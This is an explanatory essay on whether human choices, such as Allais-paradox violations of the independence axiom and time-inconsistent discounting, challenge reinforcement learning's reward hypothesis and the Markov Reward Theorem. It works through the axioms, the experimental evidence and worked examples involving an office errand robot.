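# Human time inconsistency and violations of expected utility as challenges to the reward hypothesis

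## The reward hypothesis and the five axioms behind it

The reward hypothesis is a claim about what goals are. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. For example, a robot in a maze might receive −1 for every step until it gets out, so it collects the most reward by getting out quickly. According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single numerical reward.

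Most work in reinforcement learning takes the reward hypothesis for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions. Human choices are an obvious place to look for counterexamples. People make plans and abandon them when the day comes. They also rank gambles in ways that no expected sum reproduces, and economists have been collecting examples since the 1950s. Whether such choices count against the hypothesis depends on exactly what it assumes, which was only recently set out in full. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to state completely the conditions under which Sutton's claim holds, rather than to confirm or refute it. It gives five axioms, of which four are old ones from economics and the fifth concerns time.

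### Goals as rankings of histories

Suppose an office errand robot has an owner. At each step the robot makes an observation and takes an action, and the pair forms one transition. This example uses three transitions: delivering the mail (m), watering the fern (f), and waiting in the corridor (w). A history is a finite sequence of transitions, such as w·m (wait, then deliver) or m·f·f. The empty history, ε, contains no transitions.

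Offices are unpredictable, so the owner usually chooses a lottery, which is a probability distribution over histories, rather than a single history. If the lift works six days in ten, sending the robot upstairs with the mail is the lottery 0.6m + 0.4w. In general, pA + (1−p)B is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

Her goal is then a preference relation on lotteries. A ≿ B means that she likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B that she likes it strictly more, and A ~ B that she is indifferent. Bowling and colleagues treat this relation as the whole of the goal, and it contains nothing about the environment. The owner ranks histories, and the state of the lift determines which of them she can have. To extend her preferences from histories to policies (rules for choosing actions), they assume that she prefers one policy to another when, from some step onward, the lottery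 over histories that it produces is always the one she prefers. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this one natural view among others, which is a reason for caution when people describe the hypothesis as settled.

A reward assigns a number to each transition, such as 10 for m, 6 for f and 0 for w. It is a Markov reward because it depends only on the latest transition. Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that for any preference relation, there is a Markov reward and a discount on later rewards such that comparing expected discounted totals always gives the same ranking as the preference relation.

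### Four axioms about chance

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which a preference over lotteries is equivalent to maximizing an expected value. The conditions are four axioms, each of which must hold for all lotteries A, B and C.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. The owner may be indifferent between them, but she may not decline to compare them. This is a stronger assumption than it looks. Bowling and colleagues note that some philosophers think nobody can rank justice and mercy, and that economists have developed versions of expected utility theory without completeness.

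Under the transitivity axiom, if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Strict preferences that run in a circle violate this axiom, and no numerical objective can represent them.

Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C.

Under the independence axiom, someone who prefers A to B also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend this in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* with the example of a coin that has been tossed but is still hidden. If it landed heads, she gets C whichever mixture she chooses. If it landed tails, she gets A or B, depending on her choice, and she prefers A. She therefore loses nothing by choosing the mixture with A. The argument is persuasive, but economists at first found the axiom hard to believe, and much of the evidence on human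 choice bears directly on it.

Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then there is a probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B, so some mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the owner ranks the mail above the fern and the fern above waiting, and is indifferent between a watered fern for certain and the lottery 0.6m + 0.4w. If the utility of m is set at 10 and that of w at 0, the utility of f must be 6. The two chosen values fix the scale, as two reference temperatures do for a thermometer, and continuity allows the outcomes between them to be measured on it rather than only ranked.

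By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and such that the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The preference relation determines u except for the choice of zero and unit.

### A reward with a memory

In the owner's case, the outcomes are whole histories. The four axioms therefore give each history a number, but they don't relate the number for f·f to the number for f. Suppose one watering is worth 6 to her and two in a row drown the fern, so that u(f) = 6 and u(f·f) = 1. This preference is reasonable and satisfies all four axioms.

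No Markov reward can express it if the robot's observations are the same both times. The second watering is the same transition as the first, so it must earn the same 6, and even a heavy discount cannot bring the total below 6. But a looser kind of reward exists already. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a transition t after a history h as the change in utility that t brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

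The first watering then earns 6 and the second earns −5. Over any history, these differences add up to the history's utility (taking u(ε) = 0), so maximizing the expected sum of rewards is the same as maximizing expected utility. With only the four axioms, the reward hypothesis holds trivially, provided that the reward may depend on the entire past.

If the reward depends on the full history, whoever issues it has to keep the complete record, and in general neither a bounded agent nor a bounded observer could compute it. Designers usually prefer to put the relevant part of the past into the state. If the robot has a moisture sensor, "watering a dry fern" and "watering a wet fern" become two transitions, worth 6 and −5, and the reward is Markov again. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a general method, which treats two histories as the same state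 when they end in the same place and the agent ranks every plan alike after both. However, this method can turn a finite environment into one with uncountably many states.

So in theory, a larger state lets a Markov reward express any preference that meets the first four axioms, but in practice it can make the problem much harder. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared Markov rewards with sixteen other ways of specifying an objective. They argue that none is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimize with current techniques. They add that many methods for learning a reward from people assume the reward is Markov.

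### The fifth axiom

What has to be true of a preference for a Markov reward to suffice? Bowling and colleagues start from the observation that a ranking of lotteries already contains information about strength. Suppose the owner prefers A to B by α times as much as she prefers C to D:

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).

Move the negative terms across to get u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Then divide by 1 + α, so that the weights on each side add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Each side is now the utility of a lottery, and the equation turns into an indifference:

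1/(1+α) A + α/(1+α) D ~ 1/(1+α) B + α/(1+α) C.

The utilities have dropped out. An experimenter could in principle test the statement by offering the owner the two lotteries.

Now apply this to time. Take a transition t and two lotteries A and B, and write t·A for the lottery in which t comes first and A follows. The requirement is that the preference for t·A over t·B should be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B. Substituting into the line above gives temporal γ-indifference:

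1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A,

for all A and B and every transition t, with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ(t) = 1 and the owner faces an even chance of two histories, one of which must come after a wait. She does not care which one is delayed, even if she much prefers one history to the other. With γ(w) = 0.9 she does care, because the wait shrinks the gap in value between any two histories by a tenth. Mail beats fern by 10 − 6 = 4 when both are immediate, and by 9 − 5.4 = 3.6 when both come after a wait. The factor may differ between transitions, but for a given transition it must be the same for every pair of options. A person for whom a day's wait shrinks one gap by a tenth and another by half violates the axiom, even if her choices never reverse.

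### The Markov Reward Theorem

With the fifth axiom in place Bowling and colleagues prove their main result. A preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u that represents it in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, a Markov reward r and a discount γ with

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. The proof from axioms to reward is short. The first four axioms supply u, and setting its zero at the empty history leaves only the unit free. Define r(t) as u(t). Put A = h and B = ε in the fifth axiom, take utilities on both sides and multiply out the denominators, and what remains is

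u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Since u(ε) = 0, this is the theorem's equation. Reversing the algebra proves the other direction. There is also a machine-checkable proof in the language Lean.

Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), the discounted sum used in reinforcement learning. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary exponential discounting. If γ is always 1, the sum is undiscounted, and a γ of 0 marks the end of an episode. The preference determines γ, so the designer cannot choose it for convenience.

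The theorem is an "if and only if" statement. If a goal satisfies the five axioms, a Markov reward expresses it, however subtle the goal may feel. A single violation shows that no Markov reward defined on those transitions expresses the preference exactly, even if the violation is tiny or nobody will ever face the lotteries involved. The theorem doesn't measure how badly the best approximate reward would do, which may be the more pressing question for an engineer.

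A person with a clear goal can still violate the axioms. Suppose the owner wants as many letters delivered as possible, with an average of at most one collision a day. The fast route averages 10 letters and 1.5 collisions a day, and the slow route 6 letters and 1 collision, so she prefers the slow one. If each route is mixed half and half with a day in the charging dock, the fast mixture averages 5 letters and 0.75 collisions, and the slow one 3 letters and 0.5 collisions. Both mixtures are within the limit, so she now prefers the fast one, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar small example to argue that constrained objectives, which engineers specify deliberately, can also violate continuity.

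The theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies, including which of two imperfect policies is worse. This matters because real systems seldom reach the optimum. A common reply to the objections above is that a reward can always reproduce any given behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that this is true for a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state, since a reward of +1 for following the rule and −1 for departing from it is enough. However, that reward reproduces only the top of the ranking.

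### The axioms that came before

Pitis had earlier added three axioms to the classical four. The important one here is dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to rank its plans for the next step the same way before and after it takes the present action. Value is then a reward plus a discounted future value. The discount depends on the state and action and may exceed 1, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. His motivating example is an agent that walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down but never climb back. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. These values don't look irrational, yet with one state per path and any fixed discount, a reward that values the best plans correctly puts the middle path above the high one. Recent work, including *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), still builds on the result.

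Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh got to nearly the same place with a single extra axiom, which they call memorylessness. In the notation used here, for every transition t and all lotteries A and B,

A ≿ B if and only if t·A ≿ t·B.

The owner prefers A to B exactly when she prefers t·A to t·B, so she can ignore what has already happened when she compares what might come next. Together with the first four axioms, this yields the same equation as before, except that the multiplier on the future can be any positive number. A plain undiscounted sum, the most literal reading of Sutton's words, requires a stronger axiom called additivity.

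Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms, the memoryless axiom is equivalent to their own fifth axiom if γ(t) is allowed to exceed 1. Their proof assumes that γ(t) is positive. The equivalence fails at γ(t) = 0 because nothing after t counts, so the owner is indifferent between t·A and t·B even when she prefers A to B. The memoryless axiom is easier to test on people. Testing it requires only two choices, one with an initial delay and one without, and no estimate of how strong the preferences are. An outright reversal between the two choices is incompatible with any value of γ.

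The drowned fern is such a reversal, because the owner prefers f to ε but prefers f·ε to f·f. Another example comes from earlier work by Abel and others on policies that no Markov reward can separate from the rest. An agent should turn left in one of two rooms and right in the other, and it does not matter which room gets which turn. The better turn in the second room therefore depends on the turn taken in the first. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom, and a state that records the first turn repairs it.

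### How human choices can conflict with the theorem

The person who has the goal need not be the agent that pursues it. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to a designer who ranks histories of her own observations and passes rewards to a separate machine, so the axioms then apply to her preferences. Their result is conditional on the axioms, although *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as axiomatically settled by this work. Whether people's preferences satisfy the axioms is an empirical question, and there are three ways they might appear not to.

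A person may have a stable preference that breaks an axiom. She ranks the lotteries the same way on every occasion and under every description, and she keeps her ranking when somebody points out the conflict. The owner with her collision limit could be like this. The theorem then implies that no Markov reward on the given transitions can represent her preference. If only the fifth axiom fails, enlarging the state is enough to fix this. If one of the other four fails, there is no utility function over those histories, so making the reward depend on the whole history does not help. Someone would have to describe the outcomes differently, for instance by counting disappointment as part of what happens.

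In other cases there is no single preference relation to represent. Suppose that on Monday the owner wants the robot to deliver the mail on Friday, but on Friday, having learned nothing new, she sends it to the fern. This differs from a settled view that Fridays are for mail and other days for the fern. The settled view breaks the memoryless axiom, but adding a clock to the state fixes that, and on Friday she does what she planned. The owner who changes her mind has opposite rankings of the same histories on Monday and Friday. Each ranking may satisfy all five axioms, in which case each has its own Markov reward. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't determine which reward to use. The same problem arises if her ranking depends on how somebody asks the question. On Abel and Ho's account, a reward of 7 has meaning only by referring to a preference, so when there are two preferences the number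 is ambiguous.

Finally, the preference may be sound and the behaviour mistaken. The owner wants the mail delivered, misjudges how often the lift breaks down, and sends the robot the wrong way. Bowling and colleagues answer the evidence on human irrationality along these lines, by separating goals from the behaviour that pursues them, and Pitis attributes people's violations to bounded rationality. This reading keeps both the axioms and the reward, but makes the reward harder to infer from her behaviour. It is also the easiest of the three to abuse, because an observer who can dismiss any violation as a mistake can defend the axioms against any data. Calling a choice a mistake therefore requires separate evidence, such as the person agreeing, when shown both choices, that one of them was wrong.

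## Allais's lotteries and the independence axiom

The best-known evidence against the independence axiom comes from a pair of questions that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first offers a choice between two options:

- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

The second question offers two others:

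- C: 100 million with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing.
- D: 500 million with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and then D. A guarantees a fortune, while B risks it for a larger one. In the second question, they will probably win nothing whichever option they choose, and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance, so they may as well try for the bigger prize. According to *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022), early experimenters changed little in Allais's questions except the currency, and offered hypothetical prizes of $1 million and $5 million.

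The conflict with independence is easier to see with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which decides the prize:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1m | 1m | 1m |
| B | 0 | 5m | 1m |
| C | 1m | 1m | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5m | 0 |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. The choice matters only if one of the first eleven tickets comes up, and on those tickets A is identical to C, and B to D. The only difference between the two questions is that the second replaces an 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. Under the independence axiom, that replacement cannot change a person's preference. When the preference does change, economists call it the common-consequence effect, or the Allais paradox.

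Someone who maximizes expected utility and chooses A over B has

u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.89u(1m) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1m) > 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0).

If she also chooses D over C, then

0.10u(5m) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1m) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5m) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1m).

The two conclusions contradict each other for any utility function u. Ordinary caution does not explain the pattern, because a cautious person who places little value on the extra four million can prefer A to B, but she must then prefer C to D as well.

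### The common-ratio version

Allais had a second example, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous in 1979 with smaller sums. They asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the 3,000. They also offered a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. This time 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

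The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, hence the name common-ratio effect. Each option in the second pair is a mixture of the corresponding option in the first, with weight 0.25, and nothing at all, with weight 0.75. Independence therefore requires the same answer twice. In utilities, the first popular choice means

u(3000) > 0.80u(4000) + 0.20u(0).

The second means 0.20u(4000) + 0.80u(0) > 0.25u(3000) + 0.75u(0). Subtract 0.75u(0) from both sides and multiply by four, and the result is

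0.80u(4000) + 0.20u(0) > u(3000),

which is the first inequality reversed. Allais's own version was more extreme. It set 100 million francs for certain against a 98% chance of 500 million, and then divided both chances by a hundred.

### Why a reward with a memory does not help

Suppose the errand robot's owner has Allais's preferences. Letting the robot's rewards depend on the past solved the problem of her fern, but it does not help here. Each complete history still has some total reward, u, and the expected total of a lottery is the sum of these totals weighted by their probabilities. The algebra above assumed nothing else about u, so it still applies.

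An expected sum is linear in the probabilities. If 11 percentage points of probability move from one million to a mixture of five million and nothing, the expected sum changes by the same amount wherever the other 89 points lie. But a person who chooses A and D treats that move as a loss when the other 89 points lie on one million and as a gain when they lie on nothing, so an expected sum cannot represent both choices. Adding memory can change the value of u for each history, but it doesn't change how the sum weights those values by probability.

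Preferring A to B and D to C can be consistent with expected utility if getting nothing in B counts as a different outcome from getting nothing in C or D. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than getting nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. Suppose u(0) = 0, u(1m) = 10 and u(5m) = 12. D then beats C by 1.2 to 1.1. For A to beat B as well, the nothing in B must have a utility below −10, so the difference between it and an ordinary nothing must be larger than the difference between an ordinary nothing and a million. Some people may feel that way. But the robot's state then has to include the offer that the owner declined, as well as what she received. And if every new offer creates a new set of outcomes, a utility function can be found for almost any choices, and the axioms rule out very little.

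### The variance penalty

Bowling and colleagues discuss a related case. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total, with a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the best plan is to choose the reward it did not get the first time, so that the total is always 1. No Markov reward produces this plan if the agent's observations omit the first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom, but say that a larger state overcomes it.

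A reward function can still reproduce the plan itself. Suppose the first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent then chooses 0 or 1 as the second reward, and it maximizes the mean of the total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. If the state records the first reward, the designer can give a reward of 1 for the opposite choice and 0 for the other, and the agent will learn the plan.

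Suppose a goal scores each lottery by its mean total minus three times the variance. Variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and the second term is not linear in the probabilities. A certain total of 1 scores 1, so it ranks above an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores 0.75. If each lottery is mixed half and half with a certain total of 2, the ranking reverses. The first mixture is an even chance of 1 or 2 and scores 0.75. The second gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 2 with probability 0.75, so its mean is 1.75, its variance is 0.1875 and its score is about 1.19. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function over these histories represents the goal, and recording more of the past in the state cannot fix that.

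The failure matters in practice when the coin changes. If the first reward is 1 with probability 0.8, always taking 1 has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.16, so it scores 1.32, while the opposite plan still scores 1. After receiving a 1, the agent should therefore take 0 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is biased, though its history is the same in both cases. A reward that depends only on the history cannot produce both choices. The repaired reward gives the best behaviour in one environment, but a designer would need a different reward for the next, even though the goal has not changed. Putting the coin's bias into the state would help, but the bias, like the million the owner turned down, is a fact about what might have happened.

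The underlying failure in this example may be of independence rather than the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Putting a known reward before two lotteries raises both means equally and leaves both variances unchanged, so the penalized goal satisfies the memoryless axiom. Temporal γ-indifference does fail in the form Bowling and colleagues give, which uses mixtures. After a first reward of 1, it requires a γ of 1 for two options with the same mean and different variances, but a γ of about 0.08 for two different certain totals. If the first four axioms held, however, the memoryless axiom would guarantee a single γ, possibly above 1, for each transition. So one of the first four must fail, and the mixtures above show that it is independence.

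### When the effect appears and when it reverses

Allais's examples began as thought experiments. Researchers usually measure how many people choose this way by asking the same participants both questions and sorting them into four groups by their answers. Participants who choose A and C, or B and D, are consistent with expected utility. Those who choose A and D show the standard effect, and those who choose B and C show the reverse effect.

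Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko re-analysed 81 experiments on the common-consequence problem from 29 articles, with 8,947 pairs of answers. They found the standard effect in 38 experiments, no systematic effect in 27 and the reverse in 16, and called the paradox fragile. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) then covered 143 designs from 39 articles and found the standard effect in 85, none in 43 and the reverse in 15. The common-ratio effect is therefore more robust than the common-consequence effect, though far from universal.

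How often people violate expected utility depends a lot on the size of the prizes and whether they are real. In a laboratory study by Huck and Müller, with prizes of up to about $28, only 5% of participants violated it in either direction when the money was imaginary and 8% when it was real. When they offered imaginary millions to a representative Dutch sample, about half did. The effect also appears more often in the common-ratio data when the prizes are large and imaginary.

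The description of the lotteries matters at least as much. In 1989 the economist John Conlisk gave the standard Allais questions to 236 people, of whom 44% showed the standard effect and 7% the reverse. He gave another 212 people a version with the same prizes and probabilities, in which each lottery unfolded in steps. Of these, 11% showed the standard effect and 17% the reverse. Across the experiments in an earlier version of their dataset, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that presenting the options as plain probability distributions, without steps or frequencies, raised the chance of the standard effect by 13.5 percentage points. For the common-ratio problem, they estimated a corresponding difference of 21 points.

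Both effects also depend on the lotteries' prizes and probabilities. They are more common when the middle prize is close to the highest one. Reducing the common ratio from 0.25, the median in these experiments, to Allais's 0.01 raises the share of participants who show the common-ratio effect by about 13 percentage points. The common-consequence effect depends on how B divides the probability it takes from the middle prize. Allais gave ten parts to the highest prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters divide it more evenly, the effect tends to reverse. In one such design, by Baillon and colleagues, 3% of 155 participants showed the standard pattern and 56% showed the reverse.

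Researchers have also reused the same few lotteries. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) sorted earlier experiments by their probabilities. A third of the common-ratio designs used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities. In those designs, the standard pattern was 30 percentage points more common than the reverse, compared with 19 points in the rest. For the common-consequence problem, the standard pattern was 17 points more common with Allais's probabilities, but the reverse was 3 points more common with any others.

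This fragility matters less for the reward hypothesis than for theories that predict the standard effect everywhere. A person who reliably chooses B and C violates independence just as someone who chooses A and D does, and no reward over the prizes can express either pair of choices. So evidence that the direction of the violation varies doesn't show that people obey the axiom. People's sensitivity to how the lotteries are described is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the choices as a settled goal. If people rank the same lotteries differently when the outcomes unfold in steps, there may be no single ranking for a reward to represent. Separate experiments test whether people keep such choices once somebody points out the conflict.

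### How noise can imitate the effect

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and this random variation can produce the common-ratio pattern in someone whose underlying preferences don't have it. For example, a person might maximize expected utility with u(0) = 0, u(3000) = 9 and u(4000) = 10. In Kahneman and Tversky's first question, the certain 3,000 is worth 9 to her and the gamble 8, a gap of 1. In the second, the options are worth 2.25 and 2, a gap of 0.25. She prefers the 3,000 option both times, but the smaller gap in the second question makes random variation more likely to reverse her choice.

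If each comparison now includes a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, she chooses the 3,000 about 84% of the time in the first question and 60% in the second. With independent errors, she shows the standard common-ratio pattern 34% of the time (0.84 × 0.40) and the reverse 10% (0.16 × 0.60). An experimenter who tested a few hundred people like her would report a large and significant effect.

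This is the main argument of *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024). To address this, they asked participants for amounts instead of choices. A participant might state the certain sum she values as much as an 80% chance of a given prize, and then the sum for which a 25% chance is as good to her as a 20% chance of the same prize. Under expected utility the two sums are equal, because the second question just divides both probabilities by four. Errors that average zero therefore leave the average difference between the sums at zero. With 900 online participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people ordinary paired choices, and showed that noise could produce the common-ratio effect in people without the preference.

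Asking participants to state amounts creates a separate problem, because errors in utility need not average out when converted into money. Suppose utility is the square root of money, the prize is 100, and each comparison contains an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Without errors, both answers would be 64. With them, the average is 65 in the first question and 80 in the second, because dividing the chances by four makes the same error count four times as much. This difference looks like a common-ratio effect. If participants instead state the prize that would match a certain 100, the averages are about 158 and 181, which looks like a reverse common-ratio effect. In their 2024 article, McGranaghan and colleagues mainly asked the first kind of question, with the prize fixed, so this bias would have made the effect easier to find. It does not explain why they found none, although other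 kinds of error might.

Choices can arguably still be used as evidence if we check whether the majority changes sides, which is a much stricter test than comparing percentages. If everyone shares the same preference and nobody picks the worse option more than half the time, noise can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it. The majority did reverse in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, and it reversed in the same direction in 41% of the 143 common-ratio designs. It reversed in the opposite direction in 7%.

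But majorities can also mislead when people's preferences differ. Suppose 70% of a group are like the woman above, and the other 30% prefer the gamble so strongly that they never choose wrongly. Then 59% choose the certain 3,000, and 42% choose the 25% chance of 3,000. The majority switches between the two questions, though nobody's preferences violate an axiom. If everyone errs at least as often in the second question as in the first, the first share can be at most twice the second, because those who prefer the 3,000 still choose it at least half the time. Kahneman and Tversky's 80% is more than twice their 35%, but with 95 respondents the excess is within sampling error.

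### Tests on individuals

Population shares cannot settle the matter, so it is better to ask each person the same question many times. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, did this with 115 students in Zurich. Each student faced 18 pairs of lotteries eleven times each, with real money at stake. One pair offered 16 Swiss francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21, and its companion divided both chances by four. The answers were noisy. Every student was inconsistent on at least one of the twelve relevant pairs, and students gave the same answer all eleven times in only 42% of cases.

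To separate preference from noise, the researchers used response times. People decide faster when one option is clearly better for them than when the two are close. For every length of time t, the researchers counted how often the student chose each option within t. If one option is never behind on this count and is sometimes ahead, then every model that fits the data, within a very broad class, must give that option the higher utility. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the utility function or the distribution of errors, except that errors average zero. When the counts cross, the researchers draw no conclusion. One student chose the risky lottery six times out of eleven in a scaled-down pair. A simple tally would count this as a preference, but the counts crossed, so the researchers did not.

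The method identified a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common-ratio problems, the share of students who preferred the risky lottery rose from 9% to 61%, from 12% to 65% and from 14% to 52% when the chances shrank. So at least 52%, 54% and 37% of the students with identified preferences truly reversed them in the standard direction. The common-consequence effect was weaker. The share rose from 37% to 52% in one problem and from 34% to 53% in another, and the third problem showed no effect.

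This is the best evidence that noise alone does not explain the violations, because it shows that many people have preferences that break independence in lotteries close to the classic ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that the earlier data left this open, and suggest that the valuation method missed the effect because errors in stated amounts may not be symmetric. Valuations can also show an effect that choices do not. In *Common consequence effects in pricing and choice*, participants' buying and selling prices showed strong common-consequence effects, but their choices showed no clear pattern when neither option was certain.

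The two results are easier to reconcile when the lotteries vary more widely. In their 2026 study, McGranaghan and colleagues tested 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities, and joined the two Allais problems into one. For example, a participant compares

- $27 for certain with a 90% chance of $35;
- $27 for certain with a 9% chance of $35 and a 90% chance of $27;
- a 10% chance of $27 with a 9% chance of $35.

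The first and third comparisons form a common-ratio problem, and the second and third a common-consequence problem. The first and second test another implication of expected utility, that a mixture of two options can't be better than both of them. The gamble in the second comparison is equivalent to a mixture of the two options in the first, with a 90% chance of getting the certain $27 and a 10% chance of playing the first gamble.

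Participants stated how large the high prize would have to be to make them indifferent between the two options in each comparison. The common-ratio preference was strong when the ratio was 0.1 and absent when it was 0.5 or 0.8, which helps explain the 2024 result, since that experiment used ratios of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The common-consequence preference was slightly positive when the high prize was likely (80% or 90% in the first comparison) and clearly reversed when it was unlikely. Over much of the range, people also liked mixtures more than expected utility allows. Participants' choices showed the same patterns. McGranaghan and colleagues had picked the prizes for those choices so that the biases from noise would roughly balance.

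Individual preferences again varied considerably around the averages. The most common pattern combined a common-ratio preference, a reversed common-consequence preference and a preference for mixtures, but it accounted for only 15% of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation in stated amounts reflects real differences between people and that the rest is noise. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility that they examined, including cumulative prospect theory in its usual form, predicts the most common pattern. A designer who gives up on expected rewards because of Allais's lotteries therefore has no agreed formula to replace them.

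## Money, work and food: choices that change as the date approaches

In Allais's questions, every prize arrives at the same time and only the chances vary. The fifth axiom concerns delay. The usual evidence against it comes from people who choose between a smaller option soon and a larger one later. Many of them plan to wait for the larger option, then take the smaller one when it is nearly available.

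### Three ways to discount the future

A discount function d(t) is the weight a person gives to a reward t steps away, with a weight of 1 on the present. Economists mostly use three:

- Exponential: d(t) = γ^t.
- Hyperbolic: d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k is positive.
- Quasi-hyperbolic: d(0) = 1, and d(t) = βδ^t for every t above 0.

Under exponential discounting, each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, whereas under hyperbolic discounting the proportion shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the first step of delay halves the weight and the tenth removes only an eleventh of what is left. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed in 1968, puts all the extra impatience into the first step. It multiplies every future reward by the same factor β, in addition to discounting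 it exponentially by δ. Economists call a β below 1 present bias. If β = 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz proved that only exponential discounting keeps plans consistent. Under any other discount function, some rewards will lead a person to make a plan and later want to abandon it merely because time has passed.

A person choosing between a reward of 1 at step n and a reward of c one step later prefers to wait if c is greater than d(n)/d(n+1). As the date approaches, n falls to 0. If the threshold at n = 0 differs from the earlier one, the person changes their mind for any c between the two. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the threshold is 1.1 from nine steps away and 2 on the day, so someone offered c = 1.5 plans to wait but takes the smaller reward when the day comes. To prevent all such reversals, d(n)/d(n+1) must be the same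 for all n, which makes d(t) a power of a single number γ.

Strotz's result assumes that the person applies the same discount function each day, counting delays from that day. Someone who gave each calendar date a fixed weight could use a discount function of any shape without ever changing her mind. Strotz's assumption matters a great deal in the experiments.

### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with the discount 1/(1+t). A woman at the entrance to a gym can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If she buys, she can then exercise, for −16, or go home. If she exercises, she enjoys the benefits one step later, for 30. Seen from the entrance, her three options are worth:

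- buy, exercise, enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1;
- buy, go home: −1;
- go home: 0.

The best plan is to join and exercise. Once she has joined, though, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is worth 0, so she now prefers that, although she has learned nothing new.

The fifth axiom applies to one ranking at a time, so take the woman's ranking at the entrance and include histories that begin with exercise. She values exercise·enjoy at −1 and going home at 0, a difference of −1. Now put "buy" in front of both. The histories are then worth 1 and −1, a difference of +2. The axiom says that the second difference must equal γ(buy) times the first:

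2 = γ(buy) × (−1), so γ(buy) = −2.

But γ cannot be negative. Buying the membership reverses her preference, so it also breaks the memoryless axiom. She satisfies the other four axioms because she assigns each history a number and maximizes the expected value of that number.

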